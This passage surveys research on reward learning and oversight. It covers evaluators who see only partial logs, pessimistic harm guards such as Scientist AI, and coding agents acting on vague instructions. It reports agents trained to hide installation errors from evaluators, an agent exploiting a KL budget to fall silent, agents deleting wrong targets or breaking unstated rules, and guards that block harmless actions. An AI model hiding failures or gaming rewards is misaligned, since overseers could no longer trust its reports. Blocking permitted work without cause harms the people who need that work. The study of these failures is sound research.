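In one example, an agent can try to install software with error messages visible, try with them hidden, or skip the installation. An evaluator reads the agent's log. Suppose the installation works half the time, and success is worth 6, a failure with visible errors −4, a failure with hidden errors −6, and skipping 0. Trying with errors visible is then best, with an average value of 1, while hiding them averages 0.

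A blank log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, it values a blank log at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to score 2.7 on average, so training teaches the agent to hide them. Open attempts would score higher only if the evaluator put that chance above two in three. In Lang and colleagues' version of the example, trained agents switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

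Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally prints no message. If the evaluator suspects that the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to print a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues call this failure overjustification and the earlier one deceptive inflation. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that is best under the learned reward but not under the true one must show at least one of these failures.

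Lang and colleagues then gave the learner a correct account of the evaluator's beliefs, which produced the best policy in three of four test cases where standard training had failed. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the learner can infer only an average of the rewards for those two outcomes from people's choices. A reward function that strongly favours success with hidden errors fits those choices as well as the true one does. Because many reward functions can remain possible even with a correct human model, they suggest that a learner should act conservatively across them.

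People who see everything may also misjudge what will follow. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem and simulates the later consequences of an AI system's advice so that people can judge it in hindsight. This is meant to make the feedback more accurate, so the learner has less need to model people's mistakes.

### One score for people who want different things

Annotators may disagree because they have different needs or follow different instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input.

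They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Students from richer families would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students on low incomes. Suppose 80 per cent of users are richer and lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while the other 20 per cent gain 10. Showing it gives an average gain of 1.2, but 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores showing it lower than leaving it out.

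If the poorer students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4 and hiding the information would be better. But every student would make the same choice as before, so the comparisons don't show which case is true. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone.

They also prove that the standard method ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by its average chance of beating each of the others. This can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. The ranking matches average benefit if the hidden differences affect every option in the same random way, but it departs from average benefit when a few people care much more than the rest about a particular option.

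Their remedy is a reward model that gives each response a range of scores. This range represents differences between people or instructions, so it needn't shrink with more data, unlike uncertainty from having too few comparisons. They tested the idea on chatbot data in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

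| Scoring method | Training data | Preferred harmful response | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range, without caution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range, near its lowest score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response near the bottom of its learned range, which penalizes responses that one group of annotators would reject. Learning the range did not help by itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only which responses the reward models scored higher, and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

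### How much small errors matter

No human model will be perfect, and a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, by constructing a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which Hong, Bhatia and Dragan think is unlikely to happen in practice.

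The paper also proves that if the probability of each action varies smoothly enough with the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the human model. Roughly, this condition means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

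The experiments used simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning a task, as well as data from ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The real players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the assumed model moved closer to the players' real behaviour, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, with no sudden large errors.

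These results concern the error in the reward, not the harm that follows from it. In the three-state world, where the goal is worth 100 points, overrating one state by just over 2 points is enough to give the agent the worst result instead of the best. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments magnify small reward errors in this way, and that they can't bound the harm without knowing where the agent will act. Skalse and Abate have studied the problem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Lang and colleagues cite the 2022 paper on the danger that a wrong model of the human leads to wrong rewards.

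### Averaging over human models

A learner could instead keep several models of how people choose and give each a probability. Suppose that in the three-state world it gives 10 per cent to the standard model, in which people compare only immediate rewards, and 90 per cent to the correct one, in which they also consider what comes next. Both models fit people's choices between single moves equally well, so observing more of these choices won't change the probabilities.

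Averaging the two inferred rewards gives a blend of 10 per cent value and 90 per cent true reward. Marklund and colleagues warn about this confusion. With the blended reward, the agent stays in the intermediate state, and it would move on only if it gave the standard model a probability of less than about 2 per cent. Its calculation is correct, because staying would earn 97 per step if the standard model were right, and a 10 per cent chance of that outweighs the likely loss. A pessimistic agent would move on, because its worst case is 0.97 if it moves and −1 if it stays.

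Keeping both models also gives the agent a reason to ask people for another comparison. The agent estimates that staying earns 8.8 per step on average, and that learning which model is right before choosing would raise this to 10.6. Comparing longer clips would show which model is right. Suppose one clip shows ten steps in the intermediate state, and another shows the agent reaching the goal and then waiting. The standard model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, while the correct model predicts that they will almost always prefer the second. An agent with a fixed human model would see no reason to make this comparison.

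### When behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

This only works if the learner starts with a short list of sensible human models. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner without such a list. They describe a person as a reward plus a "planner", any rule that turns a reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. With a suitable planner, any reward can explain any behaviour. For example, a chess player who keeps losing may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well.

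Inferring a person's rewards always involves some ambiguity, but watching a perfectly rational person in enough different situations removes most of it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when we don't know how rational the person is, every reward remains possible, even if we know what the person would do in every situation.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

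- The person wants nothing, and acts this way regardless of reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always makes the worst choice.

Each of these explanations takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself. With only a few extra instructions, the true explanation can also be turned into one in which the person has the opposite reward and plans in the opposite way. If a learner gives these two equal weight and averages their rewards, the rewards cancel out and the learner finds out nothing about what the person wants.

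The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and the same person's view can change with the wording of the question.

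Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these assumptions from behaviour alone. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree, so people must already share assumptions of this kind.

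Assistance games also need assumptions about how people choose. A robot that plays one perfectly has no reason to manipulate what it learns, as judged by its starting beliefs. But those beliefs include a model of how the human chooses, and the guarantee doesn't help if that model leads the robot to mistake a bias for a preference.

### Learning the human model

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. More specific assumptions have worked better. Hong and colleagues also report that Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards more accurately by learning people's false beliefs about how a system responds. In 2021, Chan and colleagues found that someone with a known bias can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational person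 would.

Another approach is to learn from people whose goals the researchers already know. Schwarzer and colleagues' supervised reward inference, from 2025, trains on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. AssistanceZero's imitation of recorded players worked similarly, because the players were following a known blueprint. Knowing the goals makes it possible to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make, which can't be done from behaviour alone. Both methods then assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals. This assumption is more plausible for building a house from a blueprint than for choosing a career or a medical treatment, where researchers have no correct goals to train on.

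## Blocking an action when a plausible hypothesis predicts harm

Some designs keep many hypotheses about the world, rather than a single best guess, and block an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts too high a chance of harm.

Suppose a safety rule allows an action only if its chance of harm is at most 1 per cent. An agent gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.90, B 0.08 and C 0.02. The action's chance of harm is zero under A, 10 per cent under B and 90 per cent under C. The table shows three ways of applying the rule and what happens if the agent drops the less probable hypotheses and rescales the rest.

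| Hypotheses kept | Best guess | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0%, allow | 2.6%, block | 90%, block |
| A and B | 0%, allow | 0.8%, allow | 10%, block |
| A only | 0%, allow | 0%, allow | 0%, allow |

C has only 2 per cent of the probability but contributes more than two-thirds of the average chance of harm, so dropping it changes whether a rule based on the average blocks the action. The worst-case rule doesn't need an accurate probability for C, but someone still has to decide which hypotheses are too improbable to count.

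### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that plans this way. The agent starts with its most probable world model and adds the next most probable until their total posterior probability exceeds a threshold β. With β at 0.95 it would keep A and B, and with β at 0.99 it would keep all three. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

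Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, which is a person or trusted program that can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would get. The agent lets the mentor choose if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

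Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that its chance of handing over falls towards zero. Under their safety theorem, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, even one its designers couldn't have described in advance.

The proof uses a "doom" model, which matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, both models make the same predictions, so observations can't change the ratio of their probabilities, which stays at its starting value, c. If β is high enough to keep the doom model in the set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor.

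The chance that the agent causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the true model's prior probability. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, β must be above 0.999999 to keep this bound below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a long time at first could raise w considerably.

The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that true rewards never fall below some positive amount. The models must also be complex enough to detect the event. The performance guarantee also requires the mentor's policy to be among the agent's models of the mentor, and it holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes.

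The theorem treats good and bad events alike. A sufficiently pessimistic medical agent would wait for the mentor to try a new drug first, even one that works. Once the mentor has tried it and rewards have continued, the evidence rules out the doom model. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The mentor flips a fair coin, but the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

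### Bounding the true chance of harm

A guard can apply the same idea to actions that another system proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee whose members have different theories, all of which fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct one.

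Some theories are more plausible than others, so the guard ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The main result is that, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action:

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory the guard keeps

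This is because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the probability stays above that level, it also stays above α, so the guard never drops the true theory.

In the three-hypothesis example, the guard keeps C if α is 0.01 but drops it if α is 0.05. If the true theory had a prior of 0.2, the bound would hold with 95 per cent probability for α = 0.01 and 75 per cent for α = 0.05.

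A simpler rule multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and uses the theory with the highest product. C's product is 0.018 and B's is 0.008, so the guard would use C's estimate of 90 per cent. By a theorem, the estimate this rule selects is at least the true chance of harm once there are enough independent observations from a fixed source. But the theorem gives no number for how many are enough, and an agent that keeps changing its behaviour doesn't produce such observations.

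Keeping several theories also helps when the evidence can't distinguish between them. Under one theory, an alarm might report real harm, while under another, "harm" just means whatever the alarm records. Their predictions are identical until someone tampers with the alarm. Bengio and colleagues note that a small enough α keeps both theories, so the guard can block the first attempt at tampering if it counts as harmful under the first theory.

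### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guards on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random set of up to ten visible features. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start.

If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The researchers set the threshold at the average reward of the best arm in a typical game, so the arms that attract the agent are also the dangerous ones. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns and varied how high a chance of explosion each guard would allow.

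- A guard that knew the hidden list had almost no explosions under a strict limit, but many when it allowed a 10 per cent chance per turn.
- A guard that used the average over lists had no explosions under strict limits. Under looser ones it had many, and the agent generally earned less than with the guard that knew the list.
- The worst-case guard rejected almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1 it rejected very little, and explosions were frequent.
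- With α in between, the worst-case guard performed much like the average one, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward.
- The simpler product rule was about as restrictive as the worst-case guard with a low α.

Limiting the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions will cause at least one 93 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent chance, the figure is still 22 per cent.

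The experiment gives little reason to prefer the worst case to the average, but its setup favours the average because the guards started with the correct prior and could update it exactly. The worst-case bound is meant to hold whichever list is the true one. Because each list has a prior of 1/1,024 here, a 95 per cent guarantee requires a very small α, below about 0.00005.

In tests with a large α, the worst-case guard's estimate was at least as high as the true chance of harm much more often than the theorem requires. But the estimate was usually too low for arms whose true chance of harm was 50 per cent. The high overall rate came from less dangerous arms, where an overestimate matters less.

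### Staying close to an imitator of people

Another way to restrain an agent is to keep its behaviour close to that of people its designers trust. Chatbot training does something similar with a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to one that predicts human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail when the agent stays close to a Bayesian imitator of people instead of to the people themselves.

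Suppose a careful employee would never send customer records to a stranger. An imitator that has never seen her in this situation might assign a 1 per cent probability to sending them. An agent that sends the records 1 per cent of the time would have zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the employee. An agent that always sends them would have a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

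The general proof uses an imitator that considers every computable account of how people behave and favours those with short programs. Some of these accounts predict that people will act as usual until a certain new event, then switch to whatever earns the most reward. As with the doom model, no evidence can rule them out before the event. Such a hypothesis stops Cohen and Hutter's agent from taking a dangerous action, but here it allows the agent to take one.

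If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits of program, the imitator gives it roughly a millionth of the probability of the ordinary account. An agent that makes the switch incurs a one-time penalty of about 14 nats and can then pursue reward for the rest of its life. More data on human behaviour barely helps, because the agent can wait for another simple event that has never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

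Another experiment tested for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. It used most of the budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget.

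With a budget of 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. That budget would allow behaviour that occurs in about one conversation in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore students even that often. Another language model rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent of comparisons, and above the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent.

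The experiment shows an agent using a small budget to move a predictive model into a pattern that people would rarely follow. But Mixtral isn't an exact Bayesian imitator, a teacher staying silent is far from catastrophic, and the experiment didn't test the claim that the behaviour earning the most reward tends to be simple.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) had already studied. The imitator assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it. If three plausible models assign probabilities of 3, 1 and 0 per cent to the employee sending the records, the imitator assigns 0, and no finite budget lets the agent send them. As long as the true model is in the plausible set, an agent that keeps its divergence from the imitator within a budget also keeps its divergence from the person within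 that budget.

These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. The theory guarantees that the cubes of its chances of asking at each step have a finite sum, which still allows many questions. If the chance at step t were t^−0.4, the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the remedy because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation to it.

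### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building Scientist AI, an AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Its intended uses include helping researchers build more capable AI safely. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design, which is built around a predictor trained to approximate the posterior probability of any statement, given its data. The data distinguish facts from reports of what someone claimed. For example, a flat-Earth website's claim that the Earth accelerates upwards enters the data as something the website published, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to let the predictor learn from human writing without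 adopting the writers' goals.

Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. A separate program, which developers can inspect, decides what to do with each prediction. Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, it compares the odds of a specified harm with and without that answer or action, and blocks anything that raises the odds too much. In the three-hypothesis example, if the chance of harm without the action is 0.1 per cent, the action multiplies the odds by about 27.

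This guard uses the average over hypotheses, not the worst plausible one, so it needs accurate probabilities for rare hypotheses such as C. The predictor can estimate the probability of harm directly, or average it over several possible explanations, weighted by their probabilities. If it gave 0.5 per cent directly and 2.6 per cent through A, B and C, a 1 per cent limit would allow the action under the first method and block it under the second. Training is supposed to remove such inconsistencies. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests current language models for them, notes that earlier studies found models breaking even simpler rules of probability.

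Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a predictor that systematically hides danger. The limit is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous, before training, at any level of accuracy. The second is the most training could multiply that share by. If the share were one in a billion and training raised it at most a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small but haven't measured either. Their safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built around the predictor.

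By late 2026, LawZero had published the theory but had not demonstrated a working product. The July paper lists requirements for the step that labels facts and claims but gives no finished algorithm. That month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing power for training and testing the main components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero's funding announcement (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, reports that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, starting with a guard for other companies' AI systems.

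### If the hypotheses or the estimates are wrong

None of these methods can respond to a danger that every hypothesis leaves out. If an action is harmful for a reason that A, B and C all omit, even the worst-case estimate of harm can be zero. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent can consider every computable world model, a class so broad that it is a weak assumption to say it contains the truth. But exact calculation with that class is impossible in practice, and a smaller class could again omit the danger.

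Bengio and colleagues (2024) note that if the true theory isn't among those considered, the posterior concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the data. Even the closest theory could predict everyday events well but a rare accident badly. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people imagine a few ways a plan could go wrong without a complete theory of the world. The predictor in the 2026 paper can use very general hypotheses, but the paper acknowledges that its theorems don't establish whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant dangers.

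The opposite problem is a guard that blocks nearly everything. A simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict that a harmless action is disastrous, as the doom model does. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed this as an open problem and suggested Cohen and Hutter's solution, a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. That works only if a suitable mentor is available when the agent needs one. Refusing to act can also be harmful, for example if a guard stops a car from leaving a level crossing. The 2026 design at least takes this into account by comparing an action with the alternative.

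Real guards will also have to approximate the posterior, usually with a neural network, and finding every plausible theory is even harder. An agent that searches for high-reward plans may then find harmful ones that the guard mistakenly allows, much as best-of-n selection finds outputs that a reward model scores too highly.

The 2026 paper addresses this with a safety margin. If the predictor's estimates are off by at most half a percentage point, a guard enforcing a 1 per cent limit should allow only actions whose estimated chance of harm is below 0.5 per cent. But the paper promises this accuracy only for most questions that arise in use, and it leaves questions designed to fool the predictor to later work.

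## Coding agents given unclear instructions

A coding agent usually keeps no list of hypotheses with probabilities. It consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model reads the request and chooses a command or an edit. The scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Later steps can take into account any doubt the model had only if that doubt appears in this text.

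### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose a user asks an agent to stop sending a monthly report to inactive customers, and nothing in the code defines "inactive". The word could mean customers who haven't ordered for a year or customers who have closed their accounts. If the agent considered both readings, it would give the first a 70 per cent probability.

1. The model writes a plan that begins "Find customers with no order in the past 12 months". The other reading doesn't appear in it.
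2. It writes a function that applies this rule, and a test that checks the function. The test passes, but it would pass whichever reading the user meant, because the same guess produced both.
3. The conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once, so the scaffold replaces it with a summary: "Inactive customers (no order in 12 months) no longer get the report. All tests pass."
4. A week later the user asks the agent to delete inactive customers' records, and the agent reuses the function.

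By the last step, the model has no new information about what the user meant, but it no longer has a reason to check, because the summary and the code both treat the rule as settled. A wrong guess would also do more harm now. After the first request, it would have meant that some customers missed a report, but the second request would destroy the records of people who still have accounts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says each summary can leave out details, such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can now keep notes when the model's context fills up, and can search the earlier text. This helps preserve doubt about the instructions only if that doubt was written in the earlier text.

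*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a missing detail loses value as an agent works. They removed a detail from each request and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's work. The table shows the percentage of tool-use tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts. A "goal" detail specifies what to produce, and an "input" detail which data to use.

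| When the agent received the detail | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 57 |
| 10% of the way through | 78 | 46 |
| 30% | 50 | 36 |
| 50% | 44 | 36 |
| 70% | 39 | 32 |
| 90% | 39 | 25 |
| Never | 40 | 33 |

A detail about the goal loses about three-quarters of its benefit if the agent receives it 30 per cent of the way through a task instead of 10 per cent. Each figure is based on a small sample of at most 28 combinations of task and model, and the experiment doesn't show whether agents kept to their first interpretation or had too much work to redo.

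Agents that could choose when to ask questions asked late or not at all. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, and its first question came 43 per cent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Removing details from software tasks

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real bug reports that human reviewers had judged clear enough to act on. A language model then shortened each report, keeping its technical terms but removing much of the detail. A second language model played the user and used the full report to answer questions.

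Agents almost never asked clarifying questions unless their instructions mentioned doing so. When required to ask, they succeeded up to 74 per cent more often than when working from the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its success rate with full reports, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54 per cent of its own.

In a second experiment, the agents received either a full report or a short one and could decide whether to ask questions. The table shows how often they asked when given a neutral instruction and when told that questions were critical to success.

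| Model | Neutral, short report | Neutral, full report | Strong, short report | Strong, full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Claude Sonnet models were much good at telling clear reports from unclear ones. Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything but had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, which repairs software about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 when given full information.

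In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two details at a time from task instructions and ran agents on the altered versions to see which missing details mattered. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 per cent of trials, and the chance to ask raised its success rate from 69 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent and did no better with the chance to ask, though its success rate without that chance was already 79 per cent. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be worse than deleting it, because agents often confidently assumed the wrong meaning. Of four prompts tried with GPT-5.2, the one that made it plan explicitly before acting led to the most questions.

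These gaps were all in the request. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks with three to five gaps each, most of which an agent discovers only once it starts work. In database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it had just the written task. An agent has to resolve every gap to succeed. If it had a 61 per cent chance of finding each of four gaps, independently, it would find all four only 14 per cent of the time. The four models tested solved 75 to 89 per cent of tasks with full information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide what to ask.

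Newer models score much higher. On 5 December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77 and GPT-6 Astra at 65. It listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 38, compared with 24 in April, so changes in the testing may account for part of the newer models' gains. But agents solve fewer than 5 per cent of these tasks without asking, so most of the improvement must come from asking better questions and making better use of the answers.

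### Acting on the wrong thing

A failed repair usually wastes only time. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions where a wrong guess does damage, such as instructions to delete old branches of code or roll back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how clearly it identified the target, and whether a mistake would be contained or spread through a shared system. The agents ran commands without asking for approval of each one.

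When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the model and scaffold. How clearly the instructions identified the target mattered most. With a unique target, 68 per cent of the runs in which agents acted were safe and correct, compared with 9 per cent with the vaguest description.

The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted: they did so in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64 per cent when it would spread. In the folder example, deleting without asking is reasonable only if the chance of destroying an only copy is below one in a thousand. If losing that copy counted as a loss of 1 instead of 100, the limit would be one in ten. An agent that weighed its doubt against the stakes would therefore ask much more often as the stakes rose.

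The scaffold also affects how often an agent asks for clarification. The same small Codex model asked in 32 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own scaffold and 11 per cent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's scaffold makes asking easier by offering it as a separate tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both scaffolds it ran in, while DeepSeek-V4 hardly ever asked. These weren't the strongest models of mid-2026, so stronger ones may ask at different rates.

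A missing restriction is even harder for an agent to notice than a missing target. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on 48 tasks. When the instructions left out the goal, agents completed 14 per cent of tasks, compared with 77 per cent with full instructions. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening confidential profiles, agents still completed 77.5 per cent, but every completed run broke the missing rule. An agent that hasn't been told a rule could still ask before opening something that looks confidential.

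The agents in this test received no replies to their questions. To estimate how much replies would have helped, AM-Bench replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same agent's average result under full instructions. This raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when goals were missing but only 3 when restrictions were missing. The agents seldom asked questions in the second case, since nothing visibly stopped them from completing the task.

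### A robot that keeps every plausible next step

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced KnowNo, a system that uses a score threshold, rather than the model's judgement, to decide when to ask. A language model suggests four possible next steps for a robot, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option, and the robot keeps those that reach the threshold. If only one remains, the robot acts, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

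For example, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal one scores 0.35 and the threshold is 0.2, the robot keeps both options and asks which bowl to use. A certainty-equivalent robot would pick the higher-scoring bowl without asking, even if it were the metal one.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold from past cases. Ren and colleagues collected 400 situations with known correct answers and recorded the score the model gave each correct answer. To keep the right option 85 per cent of the time, the basic method sets the threshold at the 341st highest of these scores. If a new situation comes from the same source, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 401st when added to the other 400. The probability that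 this score reaches the threshold is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85 per cent.

This guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 400 situations they might have collected. To be 99 per cent sure that it holds for the set they did collect, they need a more lenient threshold, which about 89 per cent of the known correct answers reach.

The system can meet its target even if the model's scores aren't accurate probabilities, but poor scores make it ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E whatever they contained, the system still met its target but asked for help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67 per cent.

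For tasks with several steps, KnowNo sets its threshold from the lowest score given to a correct step in each task. With a target success rate of 75 per cent, a robot arm sorting food succeeded in 74 per cent of trials and asked for help in 92 per cent. Without help, it succeeded in 38 per cent.

The guarantee can fail if new situations differ from the past ones, if the person answers wrongly, or if the robot misidentifies an object or drops it. It also counts all mistakes equally. If a tenth of the instructions involve a microwave and the robot gets all of those wrong but the rest right, its 90 per cent success rate still exceeds an 85 per cent target.

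Coding agents rarely face a short list of options, and an organization may not have 400 similar requests with known correct answers. Methods from 2026 therefore rely more on the model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate its doubt about the request from 0 to 1 before each action, and ask if the rating reaches a threshold. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask. In one test, its agent asked for clarification on 86 per cent of the vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask on 84 per cent of all the instructions, clear and vague.

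### Whether models know when they are guessing

Asking the model to rate its own doubt works only if it recognizes when it is guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests this with factual questions on more than 40 topics. A correct answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it by the same amount, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged, so a guess is worthwhile only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

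When the test appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43, before it revised the questions in October 2026. A model can score well without declining whenever it is unsure. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it got about 24 per cent wrong and declined only about 9 per cent, so it guessed on nearly three-quarters of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

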